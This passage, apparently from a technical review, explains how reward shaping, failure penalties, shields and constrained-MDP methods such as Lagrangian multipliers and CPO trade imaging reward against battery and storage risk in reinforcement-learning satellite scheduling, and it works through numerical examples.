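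*Reinforcement Learning-Guided Evolutionary Policy Optimization* (2026) takes a similar approach to scheduling a group of satellites. Operators set weights for observation value, energy saving and an even workload, and the same model produces a schedule to match. The method keeps the energy and storage limits separate from these preferences and scores how far each schedule violates them. Adjustable weights make the trade-off easier to change, but someone still has to decide how heavily to penalize a low battery. In a constrained formulation, they set the limit instead, and training adjusts the weight to meet it.

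### Shaping speeds up learning but can't impose a limit

Designers can also add reward purely to help the agent learn, a technique called reward shaping. An agent that earns nothing for charging may take a long time to learn that charging leads to more reward later. A small bonus when the battery charge rises would help it learn this sooner, but the agent might then charge just to earn the bonus.

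Potential-based shaping avoids this problem. The designer picks a function Φ of the state, called the potential, and adds the following to the reward at each step:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If Φ is the battery charge, the agent earns a bonus as the battery fills and gives it back as the battery drains. Added up over a long run with discounting, everything in the middle cancels:

$$\left[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\right] + \gamma\left[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\right] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

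The total added reward depends only on the satellite's starting state, not on its policy, so the best policy without shaping is still the best with it. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved this in 1999. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that they also proved a qualified converse. If designers know nothing else about the problem, this is the only form of added reward, apart from rescaling the original, guaranteed to leave the best policies unchanged.

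*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the potential of a terminal state has to be zero for the cancellation to work at the end of an episode. Otherwise the agent could keep a bonus it should have given back, which might change the best policy.

The same guarantee makes potential-based shaping useless for imposing a limit. In the earlier example, the best policy spends four steps below 20% for an extra picture. If a designer made Φ drop sharply at 20%, the agent would lose reward on crossing the line but regain it on recharging, with discounting accounted for, so the four steps would still be worthwhile. To change the best policy, the designer has to add a penalty that doesn't cancel. Hao's rising penalty does this by subtracting reward when the agent is close to a pillar and never giving it back.

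BSK-RL's resource reward doesn't cancel out either if the designer applies it to the battery level at every step. At 0.01 points per step, a full battery would earn as much in 50 steps as a picture worth 0.5, so the agent could score well just by staying charged. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses of this kind can also favor longer episodes over finishing the task.

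Some designers therefore use reward shaping only for goals they are willing to trade off. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses it for reaching a target and for comfort, and handles safety with separate constraints.

### How often do penalized agents break limits?

Published results rarely show what an agent learns when exceeding a spacecraft's resource limits only reduces its reward. *On the Role of AI in Managing Satellite Constellations* (Stock, Fraire and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent from ConstellAI, a project funded by the European Space Agency. The agent schedules imaging and downlink for up to 100 satellites and is penalized when a battery runs flat or a memory overflows. In the paper's model, a satellite can still transmit with an empty battery and collect data with a full memory, and the agent receives the usual reward minus the penalty.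 If the penalty were smaller than the reward for downlinking, the agent would do best to keep transmitting on a flat battery.

Stock and colleagues call the penalties strong but report neither their size nor the number of breaches. They compare methods by average reward after subtracting penalties. With 50 and 100 satellites, simulated annealing, a conventional search method, beat the learned agent, but the combined score doesn't show whether it collected more data or broke fewer limits.

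When Li and colleagues removed the action mask and relied on penalties, 5.2% of the policy's choices broke at least one of the planner's rules, compared with 7.8% for a standard PPO agent. At one decision per minute, that is roughly 75 to 112 forbidden choices a day. But the rules also cover clouds, pointing and targets already photographed, so most of these choices may have had nothing to do with energy or storage.

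An agent can sometimes learn to manage a resource without a penalty. In *Reinforcement Learning for Space-to-Space Surveillance*, another Boulder study, Huterer Prats, Schaub and Wheeler train an agent to control a satellite that photographs other objects in orbit. The agent isn't penalized for filling its data storage, but it earns reward when useful pictures reach the ground. It learned to send them down while the satellite was in the Earth's shadow, when many of its targets were dark anyway.

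A shield took over if storage reached 99% or the battery fell below 20%. It intervened an average of 3.26 times per run with the learned policy, compared with 22.82 times with a simple rule that always picked the target needing the smallest turn. The learned policy took slightly fewer well-lit pictures than the rule (84.5 against 86.9) but delivered slightly more of them (71.1 against 69.8). The comparison favors the agent a little because the rule did not try to manage resources, but it does show that rewarding delivery can teach an agent to make room for new pictures.

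### Limits that operators would really trade

Penalties take a line or two of code, work with any reinforcement-learning algorithm and need no extra software on the satellite. They can also teach an agent to leave room for something it can't measure, as Hao's arm did with the pillars, whereas a shield would need that measurement during flight.

A running penalty also lowers the agent's reward immediately. Li and colleagues discount rewards by 1% per one-minute step, so a reward five hours away counts for only about 5% of its full value. An agent trained that way has little reason to save energy for tomorrow unless using it is penalized today.

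Penalties suit limits that the spacecraft should respect only when doing so loses little reward, such as a full data store or a cautious battery margin. Operators can set the penalty weight by asking how long they would let the spacecraft break the limit for a given reward. If they would accept two steps below the battery margin for a picture worth 0.5, but not three, the weight per step should lie between 0.17 and 0.25.

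No ordinary number of pictures would make up for an empty battery that ends the mission. Lu and colleagues point out that penalties encourage an agent to respect a limit but don't enforce it. Designers can still combine a penalty with a stricter safeguard. In Li and colleagues' work, penalties for using resources influence how freely the probe uses energy while it has plenty, and an action mask takes over when it gets close to the reserve.

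## What changes when breaking a limit ends the episode?

An agent that only loses points for an empty battery can carry on and earn them back. If the simulation ends when the battery empties, the agent loses every reward it would have earned afterwards. Most of the Boulder experiments end the simulation this way, and some also subtract a failure penalty.

### The risk an agent accepts

Suppose the satellite can take a picture worth r, with a probability q that doing so ends the episode. Charging earns nothing now but carries no risk. Let V be the discounted future reward that the agent expects if the satellite survives, and assume for simplicity that it is the same after either choice. If the failure penalty is P, imaging has an expected return of

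$$r + (1-q)V - qP$$

while charging has a return of V. Imaging is therefore the better choice whenever

$$q < \frac{r}{V+P}$$

With r = 1 and V = 40, an agent that faces no failure penalty should take the picture at any risk below 2.5%. A penalty of 40 halves that threshold, and a penalty of 1,000 lowers it to about 0.1%, but no finite penalty brings it to zero. A real agent should be a little more cautious than the formula implies, because imaging uses charge and so slightly reduces the reward the satellite can expect later.

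The threshold applies to each decision separately, and the risks add up. An agent that takes a 2% risk ten times will lose the satellite in 18% of runs. The probability of failure over a mission depends on both P and how often risky choices come up.

Without a failure penalty, the scale of the rewards doesn't affect the threshold. If every picture becomes worth twice as much, r and V both double and the threshold stays at 2.5%. With a penalty of 1,000, the same change nearly doubles the threshold, from 0.096% to 0.185%, so the designer would have to raise the penalty to keep the threshold the same. A single exceptional picture raises the threshold with or without a penalty. With V = 40 and no penalty, a picture worth 10 justifies a 25% risk of losing the satellite.

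### The last orbit of training

V shrinks as the episode nears its end. If the simulation stops after a fixed number of orbits and later rewards don't count, V is zero at the last decision and the threshold becomes r/P. If there is also no failure penalty, any picture is then worth any risk. An agent that can observe the time left can learn to take its risks at the end.

Truncation reduces this problem by adding

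$$\gamma \hat{V}(s_T)$$

to the return, where s_T is the final state and V̂ is the value that the network estimates for it. A satellite that reaches the time limit with a nearly flat battery should get a low estimate, and one with a full battery a high one, so the agent still has a reason to charge near the end. After a broken limit, this term is zero.

BSK-RL truncates episodes at the time limit by default, according to AVS Lab's *API Reference*, but designers can choose termination instead. Stephenson and Schaub did so in their demonstration. Stephenson and colleagues tried both on a satellite with unlimited power and found that they performed equally well. They then chose termination arbitrarily for the rest of their work, including the experiments with a power limit, and gave the agent a clock. But a satellite with unlimited power can't run out of it, so the comparison doesn't show that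 agents learn equal caution under both methods.

The discount factor also affects how much the agent has to lose. If it expects to earn an average of r̄ per decision indefinitely, then

$$V = \frac{\bar{r}}{1-\gamma}$$

At 0.4 points per decision, V is 40 when γ is 0.99 and 400 when γ is 0.999. For a picture worth 1 point, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 lowers the threshold from 2.5% to 0.25% without any failure penalty. If γ stayed at 0.99, the designer would need a penalty of 360 to reach the same threshold.

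Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub took this approach in their study of shields. They set the failure penalty to zero and the discount factor to 0.999 to encourage survival, and treated their three-orbit episodes as truncated. The high discount factor would have had much less effect without truncation. If an episode terminates after 90 decisions, an agent earning 0.4 points per decision can lose at most 36 points by failing.

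### What does a penalty of −1 buy?

BSK-RL subtracts 1 point by default when the satellite fails. How cautious this makes the agent depends on how much reward it can earn. In Stephenson and Schaub's demonstration, the agent can earn at most 1 point over the five-orbit episode, so a three-minute scan is worth at most 0.0063. The simpler of Herrmann and Schaub's two problems has 50 targets, and each picture earns at most 0.02. Other designs give up to 1 point for every picture.

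The formula gives these thresholds for each case, assuming that the agent still expects to earn 0.5 points in the first two and 40 in the third:

| Setting | Value of one scan or picture | Accepted risk, no penalty | Accepted risk, penalty of 1 | Accepted risk at the last decision, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stephenson and Schaub's demonstration | 0.0063 | 1.3% | 0.42% | 0.63% |
| Herrmann and Schaub, simpler problem | 0.02 | 4% | 1.3% | 2% |
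| Pictures worth up to 1 each | 1 | 2.5% | 2.4% | 100% |

In the first two cases, the penalty cuts the accepted risk to a third and keeps it low until the end of the episode, but in the third it has almost no effect. With the default penalty, the agent in that case would value the satellite's survival at the reward it stands to lose plus the reward for one good picture. AVS Lab's *Shielded training with action masking and action replacement*, another tutorial for the package, sets the penalty to 10, which would lower the threshold in the third case only to 2%.

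The agent makes about 158 decisions in an episode, so if every decision carried a 0.42% risk of failure, nearly half the satellites would fail. Most decisions carry almost no risk, which is how the great majority of the demonstration's satellites could still survive.

Researchers usually choose a penalty of −1 for reasons unrelated to how much risk is acceptable. In their study of curriculum learning, which varies the difficulty of the simulation during training, Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub chose it to keep the total reward between −1 and 1. They also divided the scanning reward by the length of the episode. One scan therefore earns at most 1/90 of a point in an episode of 90 decisions but 1/450 in an episode of 450, while the penalty stays the same. With half a point still to earn, the highest risk of failure worth taking for one scan falls from 0.74% to 0.15%. If the policies trained on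 longer episodes survive better, the penalty's greater size relative to the reward for each scan may be part of the reason.

Designers who do have an acceptable risk in mind can rearrange the formula:

$$P = \frac{r}{q} - V$$

Suppose an agent expects a return of V = 40 from the rest of the episode. To make it refuse a picture worth 1 whenever the risk of breaking the limit exceeds 0.1%, designers would need to add a failure penalty of 960. They would have to estimate V first, and V changes as the policy improves.

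### When failing early pays

The formula assumes that the agent can expect positive reward from continuing. Running penalties can make V negative, and then ending the episode gives a higher return. Suppose the satellite enters shadow with little charge and loses 0.1 points for each of the next 30 decisions because its battery is below the margin. After that it can earn 2 points before the episode ends. Without discounting, survival is worth −1. An agent that empties its battery at once avoids that loss, so failing as quickly as possible is the best policy unless the failure penalty is more than 1.

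Whenever designers combine terminal failures with penalties for low margins, idling or energy use, the agent may learn to break a limit early to escape further penalties. Designers can avoid this by keeping the reward for each step before failure at zero or above, or by making the failure penalty worse than the lowest total reward the agent could get by surviving.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) closes the loophole another way, by treating failure as a state that the agent can never leave and where it loses C points at every step. Failing therefore no longer ends the losses. Losing C points per step forever has the same discounted value as a single penalty of C/(1 − γ).

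### How large is large enough?

The same paper works out how large C has to be for safe actions always to beat unsafe ones. It compares the worst possible safe future with the best possible unsafe one. Suppose the reward at each step lies between r_min and r_max, and an unsafe action leads to failure within at most H steps. At best, the agent earns r_max for H steps and then loses C per step forever. A safe action earns at least r_min forever. The safe action is sure to win if

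$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, if failure follows within 10 steps, the per-step penalty C after failure has to exceed 0.11, equivalent to a single penalty of about 11. If failure can take 100 steps, the single penalty has to exceed 173, because the agent can collect more pictures before the satellite fails and the delay makes the penalty count for less.

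A satellite battery that is too low at the start of an eclipse will run flat within the hour, whereas wheel momentum can build up over many orbits. A penalty large enough to protect the battery may therefore be too small to protect the wheels, even though either failure ends the simulated episode.

This guarantee holds only if there is an action that never leads to failure. When every action carries some risk, a penalty can at best minimize the probability of failure. *ROSARL* (2023) defines a safe policy as one that achieves this minimum. It derives a penalty large enough to make the best policies safe in this sense, and shows that the penalty needed depends on the size of the problem.

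If imaging always adds a little risk, the policy that minimizes the probability of failure never takes a picture, and few operators would want that on a satellite. Operators who accept a 1% risk over the mission want a policy that takes more risk than this but less than one trained with no penalty, and the designer has to find the value of P that produces it.

Some failures are also beyond the agent's control. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) examines when a problem with a penalty has the same solutions as one that forbids failure, but only for starting states from which the system can stay safe. In the unwinnable episodes of Stephenson and Schaub's demonstration, the agent incurs the penalty whatever it does, so it gets the most reward by scanning until the battery is empty. A real satellite in that state might still have a chance of surviving if it saved its last charge for the radio.

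### Five failure penalties behind a shield

Stephenson and colleagues tested how awareness of power affects a satellite's schedule. Their satellite had a 120 watt-hour battery and drew 20 watts continuously, plus 10 watts while the camera was on. They trained five policies, each with a different failure penalty, on picture requests spread evenly over the Earth, and another five on requests clustered around cities. The agent could observe its charge, the times of the next eclipse, and the total value of the requests in each of the next 20 five-minute intervals, which together cover about one orbit.

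For comparison, they trained a policy on a satellite with unlimited power, so it did not need to learn when to charge. They tested all the policies on the power-limited satellite with a shield that forces charging when the battery is low. They then measured how much reward each policy lost compared with a satellite that never needs to charge.

With evenly spread requests, the policy that did not account for power did nearly as well as the others. The power-aware policies had learned to let the battery run lower than the shield allows, so the shield triggered most of their charging. They did clearly better only when requests were sparse enough, at roughly 500 to 3,000 worldwide, to leave some gaps for charging.

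When the requests were around cities, the best power-aware policy beat the comparison policy at every density. It often earned nearly as much as a satellite with unlimited power would have, because it charged over oceans and other areas with few requests.

To see why clustering matters, suppose an orbit has 20 five-minute intervals and the satellite must spend six of them charging. If each interval offers 10 points, the satellite gives up 60 points no matter which six it uses. If the same 200 points are instead concentrated in ten intervals worth 20 each, an agent that looks ahead can charge during the ten empty intervals and lose nothing, as long as six of them are in sunlight. A shield that responds only to battery level will charge in a busy interval about half the time and still lose about 60 points.

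The power-aware policies also kept the battery fuller on average in the city tests. Stephenson and colleagues interpret this as the agent avoiding getting close to failure. The battery could also be fuller because the agent had so much time to charge without giving anything up.

The experiment provides little evidence about which failure penalty is safest, because the shield was meant to prevent the failures that the penalty discourages. The comparison in the city tests also gives a slight advantage to training with power limits, because it compares the best of five policies with a single policy trained without those limits.

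Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub report that in the 2024 conference version of the study, AAS 24-012, policies trained with zero failure penalty and no shield, then given a shield for deployment, outperformed policies trained with a large penalty. This fits the risk formula, because once a shield handles emergencies, a large penalty mostly makes the agent give up pictures to avoid small risks that the shield would have dealt with.

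A large penalty can also make learning harder. If pictures bring in about 40 points per run and 1% of runs end with a 1,000-point penalty, failures alone give the score a standard deviation of about 100 points. The algorithm then has to detect the effect of a slightly better picture schedule among much larger swings caused by rare failures.

The argument for setting the penalty to zero depends on using the shield in flight. Without a shield, only about half of Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub's satellites lasted 90 orbits.

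### Building the safety rule into the task

Reed, Schaub and Lahijanian (2024), in *Shielded Deep Reinforcement Learning for Complex Spacecraft Tasking*, generate both the reward and the terminal condition from a written specification. They use linear temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen eventually, next or always. For a simple task, the specification has two parts:

- Eventually take a picture of the target with a pointing error below 0.008 radians while rotating more slowly than 0.002 radians per second.
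- Always keep the battery at 20% or above and the wheels at or below 80% of their maximum speed.

An algorithm turns the specification into an automaton, a diagram of the stages of the task with rules for moving between them. The agent earns a reward for reaching the final stage, and the automaton then resets so that the agent can earn it again. In longer tasks, the agent also earns a reward for reaching each intermediate stage. If the satellite breaks the safety rule, the automaton enters a state from which the agent can no longer meet the specification. The agent then loses 1 point and the episode ends.

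The safety rule moves the terminal line from the physical limit to the margin, so that a training episode ends at 20% charge instead of at an empty battery. Reed and colleagues trained policies with and without this rule and ran each one 1,000 times. The results below are for policies flying without a shield:

| Task | Safety rule in training | Completed the task | Crossed a safety margin | Spacecraft failed |
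|---|---|---|---|---|
| One picture | No | 99.6% | 27.1% | 3.4% |
| One picture | Yes | 99.0% | 3.5% | 0% |
| Five pictures | No | 92.7% | 55.3% | 10.9% |
| Five pictures | Yes | 90.9% | 11.7% | 1.4% |

In the one-picture task, 35 runs crossed the margin despite the rule, but none failed, because the margin left enough room for the policy's mistakes before the physical limit. Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The orbit and target were also the same in every run, which makes the task easier than real operations.

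The safety rule seems to hardly reduce the number of completed runs, but a run counts as complete after a single good picture in five hours, so a policy could lose many later pictures and still complete as many runs. The average training score, which counts repeated pictures, fell by about 6%, from 3.295 to 3.1. That score also includes the points the agent lost for breaking the rule.

In the harder five-picture task, the satellite had to alternate between two imaging modes, and its orbit and targets varied from run to run. Reed and colleagues also tried training with an earlier form of the reward, which the agent receives only after completing the whole sequence. Even though the specification included the safety rule, 38.9% of runs with that reward ended in spacecraft failure, compared with 1.4% when the agent was rewarded for each stage.

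Rewarding pictures more often made the satellite safer because an agent has to receive rewards before it can learn to avoid losing them. If the agent almost never completes five pictures in training, its estimate of V stays near zero, and losing the satellite reduces its expected future reward very little. The sparse reward produced more failures than leaving out the safety rule (38.9% against 10.9%). Reed and colleagues attribute almost all of the gap between their two rewards to sparsity, given the same amount of training. But they also changed other parts of the earlier reward, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity.

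### Limits that don't fit a terminal state

When breaking a limit ends the episode, the agent loses nothing by running close to the limit, except through the risk of crossing it. Reed and colleagues add a margin by raising the limit to 20%, but training then always stops at 20%, so the agent never practises recovering from 15%. If the real satellite drops to 15%, perhaps because a panel has degraded, good decisions matter most, but the policy has to act in a situation it has never seen.

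If breaking a limit ends the episode, the agent also loses as much future reward for spending three weeks in safe mode as for losing the satellite, so it will give up too many pictures to avoid safe mode.

A designer could instead simulate the interruption by letting the episode continue with three weeks of zero reward. But with a decision every three minutes and a discount factor of 0.999, rewards after the interruption would count for only 0.004% of their value, so the agent would treat entering safe mode almost the same as losing the spacecraft. At a discount factor of 0.99999, those rewards would keep about 90% of their value, but estimating value over such a long future is much harder.

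Rare failures are the hardest to train an agent to avoid, because it learns from a terminal state only by reaching it. As the policy improves, it fails less often and has fewer failures to learn from. Stephenson and colleagues update their policy after every 3,000 decisions, or roughly seven or eight episodes. If one episode in 1,000 ends in failure, fewer than one update in 100 includes a failure. The other updates can keep pushing the policy towards more imaging and less charging.

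Some failures may never occur during training. Suppose an unusual combination of high wheel speeds, low charge and a long eclipse destroys the satellite once in every 100,000 three-orbit episodes. An agent trained for 25,000 episodes has a 78% chance of never encountering this failure, in which case the size of the failure penalty makes no difference. Over a five-year mission, the same failure would destroy about 9% of satellites.

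Designers can make failures more common in training by making the simulated satellite harder to keep operating. Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub do this with smaller batteries and stronger external torques. They expect an agent that starts under these conditions to learn to survive first and to improve its imaging as conditions ease. The agent gets more experience with the failures the designer chose to make more likely, but it can't learn about faults that the simulator doesn't include.

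## What does a constrained formulation add to a fixed penalty?

With a fixed penalty, designers have to keep re-estimating how many points to deduct for a failure. In a constrained formulation, they specify the acceptable risk instead, and the training algorithm searches for the penalty that achieves it.

### A limit on expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an ordinary MDP in which each step produces a cost as well as a reward. Eitan Altman laid out the theory in a 1999 book, and Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, developed an algorithm that applies it to large neural networks. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return among those that keep their expected total cost within a limit d:

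$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Here J_R(π) is the expected return of policy π, and J_C(π) is its expected total cost. A satellite with several resources can have a separate cost and limit for each.

Designers choose what counts as a cost. If the cost is 1 on the step when the satellite fails and 0 on every other step, the average total cost over many runs is the share of runs that fail. Setting d to 0.01 then requires the agent to keep the probability of failure at or below 1%. An operator can choose that number without knowing how many points a picture earns. If exceeding a limit does no lasting harm, the cost could instead be the minutes a component spends above some temperature, and d the average number of minutes allowed per run.

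### Training sets the price

Most algorithms for CMDPs fold the limit into a single expression called the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda \left[ J_C(\pi) - d \right]$$

The Lagrange multiplier λ is a weight that can't go below zero. Training alternates between two steps:

1. With λ held fixed, the policy learns from the reward r − λc, just as it would with an ordinary penalty.
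2. The algorithm measures how much cost the policy incurs and adjusts λ:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \alpha \left[ J_C(\pi) - d \right]\right)$$

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier λ as "a learned price of constraint violation". The step size α sets how fast λ changes. With α at 1,000 and a failure limit of 1%, λ rises by 20 if 3% of runs fail and falls by 10 if none do.

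*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that any ordinary learning algorithm can carry out the first step. A common choice is PPO, and the combination is called PPO-Lagrangian. It trains a second value network to predict future costs, so each action has one advantage for reward and another for cost. The policy update then uses the reward advantage minus λ times the cost advantage.

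Once λ settles, the agent solves the same problem as an agent with a fixed penalty of that size. The constrained formulation adds an automatic search for the penalty weight, which runs again whenever designers retrain the policy. If new customers double the value of every picture, λ should roughly double during retraining and keep the failure rate near its limit, whereas designers would have to raise a fixed penalty by hand.

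A constrained formulation saves more work when there are several limits. Each limit has its own multiplier, so designers don't have to try out combinations of weights for the battery, data store and wheels. They still have to choose a starting value and a step size for each multiplier.

### Three policies and a 1% limit

Suppose training can produce only three policies, and the operator will accept a 1% risk of losing the satellite during the mission. The table gives each policy's average return and failure rate, followed by its score under three fixed penalties. The score is the return minus the failure rate times the penalty.

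| Policy | Return | Failure rate | Score, penalty 30 | Score, penalty 500 | Score, penalty 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 100 | 10% | **97.0** | 50.0 | −100.0 |
| Middle | 97 | 2% | 96.4 | **87.0** | 57.0 |
| Cautious | 70 | 0.1% | 70.0 | 69.5 | **68.0** |

The bold and middle policies tie when

$$100 - 0.10P = 97 - 0.02P$$

which gives P = 37.5. The middle and cautious policies tie when

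$$97 - 0.02P = 70 - 0.001P$$

which gives P ≈ 1,421. Below 37.5 the agent chooses the bold policy, between the two values the middle one, and above 1,421 the cautious one. No penalty produces a 1% failure rate. A designer who raised the penalty step by step would see the failure rate stay at 2% until P passed 1,421, then drop to 0.1% and take 27 points of return with it.

The constrained problem has a better answer if the agent may choose between policies at random. Let p be the probability of flying the middle policy, with the cautious one as the alternative. The failure rate is exactly 1% when

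$$0.02p + 0.001(1-p) = 0.01$$

so p is about 47%. The expected return is then 0.47 × 97 + 0.53 × 70, or about 82.8 without rounding p. That is nearly 13 points more than the cautious policy earns, and the limit still holds on average.

Other constrained problems can also require randomness. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) explains that meeting a limit exactly sometimes requires choosing randomly among actions, because every fixed choice either breaks the limit or leaves part of it unused.

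### Would the operator of one satellite want the mixture?

The mixture makes sense for a company with 100 satellites. The company could run the middle policy on 47 of them and the cautious policy on 53, expect to lose about one satellite, and collect nearly 13 points more per satellite than if it ran the cautious policy on all of them.

An operator with a single satellite would in effect toss a weighted coin before launch. The satellite would then fly with a risk of either 2% or 0.1%, never the 1% the operator asked for. The middle policy carries the 2% risk, so an operator who finds that unacceptable shouldn't fly it even when the coin picks it. An operator who accepts 2% has no reason to toss the coin, because flying the middle policy every time earns 97.

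An operator who assigns a fixed penalty to losing the satellite never gains by choosing between the two policies at random either. If the penalty is 1,421, the policies are equally good, and at any other value one of them is better. Random choice is better only for an operator who treats the 1% limit as applying to the average.

Dividing the mission between the two policies would be more sensible than choosing one by coin toss. If return and risk both build up evenly over time, flying the middle policy for 47% of the mission and the cautious policy for the rest gives about a 1% risk and a return of about 82.8. The operator could also save the middle policy for the months with the best targets.

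A neural-network policy usually randomizes in another way, at each decision. In a given state, it might image with 47% probability and charge with 53%. Engineers who want predictable behavior in orbit may set the satellite to always take the most probable mode. It would then always charge in this state, which is safe but gives up return. If the probabilities were reversed, it would always image, and the satellite could exceed a limit that the policy met in training.

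The single-satellite operator might prefer a fourth policy with a return of 80 and a failure rate of 1%, which meets the limit and returns 10 points more than the cautious policy. But no fixed penalty would select it, because either the middle or the cautious policy scores higher at every value of P. The Lagrangian scores policies the same way at each value of λ, so it would not select the fourth policy either. A policy with a 1% failure rate needs a return of at least 82.8 to score highest at some value of λ.

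### The multiplier overshoots

The same example shows what happens when an algorithm adjusts λ during training. λ starts at zero with a step size of 1,000, and we assume the agent always finds the best policy for the current λ. The bold policy fails ten times as often as the limit allows, so λ rises by 90 and the agent moves to the middle policy. λ then rises by 10 per update until it passes 1,421. At that point the agent switches to the cautious policy, and λ falls by 9 per update, soon dropping back below 1,421.

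From then on the agent alternates, with about nine updates on the middle policy for every ten on the cautious one. Averaged over training, this gives the optimal mixture, which is 47% middle policy. But engineers launch only one of the policies from training, and whether its risk is 2% or 0.1% depends on when they stop training.

Real policies change gradually, which adds a delay and makes the swings larger. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) likens the usual update to a controller that responds only to the accumulated error. λ keeps growing while the failure rate is above its limit and peaks just as the rate gets back to the limit, so the policy continues to grow more cautious than necessary. Then λ falls for too long, and failures return.

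Their remedy comes from industrial control. A PID controller responds to the present error and its rate of change as well as to the accumulated error:

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ K_P\, e + K_I \sum e + K_D \max(0, \Delta e)\right)$$

Here e is the measured cost minus the limit, Δe is its latest change, and the three K values are gains that the designer sets. If costs rise quickly, the last term raises λ before the policy is far over its limit, but the term is zero when costs fall. The first term shrinks as costs come back towards the limit, so λ peaks earlier and overshoots less. Stooke and colleagues reported the best results up to that time on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, and found their method less sensitive to its settings than the usual update.

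Later work supports the diagnosis but is less positive about the remedy. *CSPO* (2026) notes that the extra terms add settings to tune. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) varied the gain on the rate of change in a task where a simulated car pushes an object. The violation rate was 50.6% and the average cost 35 at a gain of 1, compared with 99.8% and 121 at a gain of 0.001. In a second car task, the violation rate stayed above 99% at all three gains tested. The paper's own controller, which estimates disturbances and cancels them, cut violations by up to 74% compared with earlier multiplier methods.

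*LOCU* (2026) tested PID multipliers on several constraints at once, which is closer to a satellite's situation. Only a narrow range of gains kept the costs steadily near their limits. When one policy has to satisfy several constraints, a change that satisfies one can push another over its limit. For example, a satellite that spends more time charging its battery has less time to empty its data store.

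All of these papers propose a competitor to the PID method, and researchers have more reason to tune their own algorithm than an older one. But the papers all describe oscillation as a remaining problem, and new remedies are still appearing. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from the fact that the Lagrangian is linear in λ. For a fixed policy, the best λ is therefore zero if the policy meets its limit and the maximum if it doesn't. They change the objective so that the best λ can lie in between, and report that their method stayed within its average-cost limit in all six test settings.

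Whichever update they choose, satellite designers would benefit from saving many versions of the policy during training, measuring each one's failure rate over many new runs, and launching the best one that meets the limit. The fourth policy from the example could then be selected if it appeared during training.

### Limiting each update

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced, limits each update to policies that are close to the current one and have an estimated cost within d. Among these, it looks for the policy with the highest estimated return. The policies close to the current one form a trust region, where estimates based on the current policy's data are still reliable. CPO has no multiplier that builds up from one update to the next.

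The estimates can be wrong, so an update can still break the limit. Achiam and colleagues proved how far:

$$J_C(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\eta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here η is the size of the trust region, and ε is the largest change in expected future cost that the new policy's choices would make in any one state, calculated from the old policy's cost estimates.

For a satellite that makes hundreds of decisions a day, this bound is too loose to use. With γ at 0.999 and η at 0.01, the last term is about 141,000 times ε. If the new choices raised the probability of failure by 0.01 percentage points in a single state, the bound would allow an expected cost 14 above the limit, even though the cost here is a probability and can't exceed 1. Typical updates do far better than this worst case, but an operator couldn't cite the bound as evidence that the risk of failure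 is within 1%.

CPO's main attraction is that it is designed to keep the policy within the limit throughout training. Achiam and colleagues have in mind machines such as an industrial robot arm, which could damage itself or injure someone while it learns. Lagrangian methods meet a limit only on average and only once training has converged, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a survey of learning methods for mobile networks. This shortcoming matters little when a policy learns in a simulator, where no real satellite can be lost, but it would matter a great deal if the policy went on learning in orbit.

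*GUARD* (2023), a benchmark of simulated robots, found Lagrangian methods the safest overall, with CPO-based methods second. CPO-based methods earned nearly as much reward as unconstrained agents but gave up safety to do so, especially on robots with many joints, though they learned safe policies well on simpler robots. An agent that chooses among half a dozen flight modes is arguably closer to the simpler robots, so the ranking may not hold for satellites. Researchers are still building on CPO, most recently in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026).

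### A 1% risk over what period?

The expected cost equals the probability of failure only if every failure counts the same, whenever it happens, but CMDP algorithms usually discount costs as well as rewards. With a discount factor γ of 0.999 and a decision every three minutes, a failure a month into the mission adds almost nothing to the expected cost.

If the risk is the same at every decision, the discounted cost is roughly the risk per decision times 1,000, so a limit of 1% allows a risk of about 1 in 100,000 per decision. At that risk, the satellite would have less than a 0.02% chance of surviving the roughly 877,000 decisions in a five-year mission, even though its policy met the 1% limit. To keep the risk over five years to 1%, designers would have to set the discounted limit at about 0.001%.

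They can avoid some of this distortion by using a separate discount factor for costs, or by not discounting costs within an episode. The limit then applies to one training episode. If an episode lasts three orbits, a 1% risk over five years becomes a risk of about one in 920,000 per episode.

No training run could measure a failure rate that low. A policy with ten times the permitted failure rate would probably complete a long training run of 25,000 episodes without a failure. The algorithm would then lower λ, which would encourage the agent to take more risks.

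Even a limit of 1% per episode gives a noisy signal. If each update covers eight episodes and the true failure rate is exactly 1%, 92% of updates contain no failures, and λ drifts down. In the rest, the measured rate is at least 12.5%, and λ rises by at least 11 times as much as it falls in an update without failures. The measured rate is correct on average, but measuring a 1% rate to within about 0.2 percentage points takes roughly 2,500 episodes, a tenth of a training run. Designers can average over many updates, but λ then responds more slowly, and the delay makes it overshoot.

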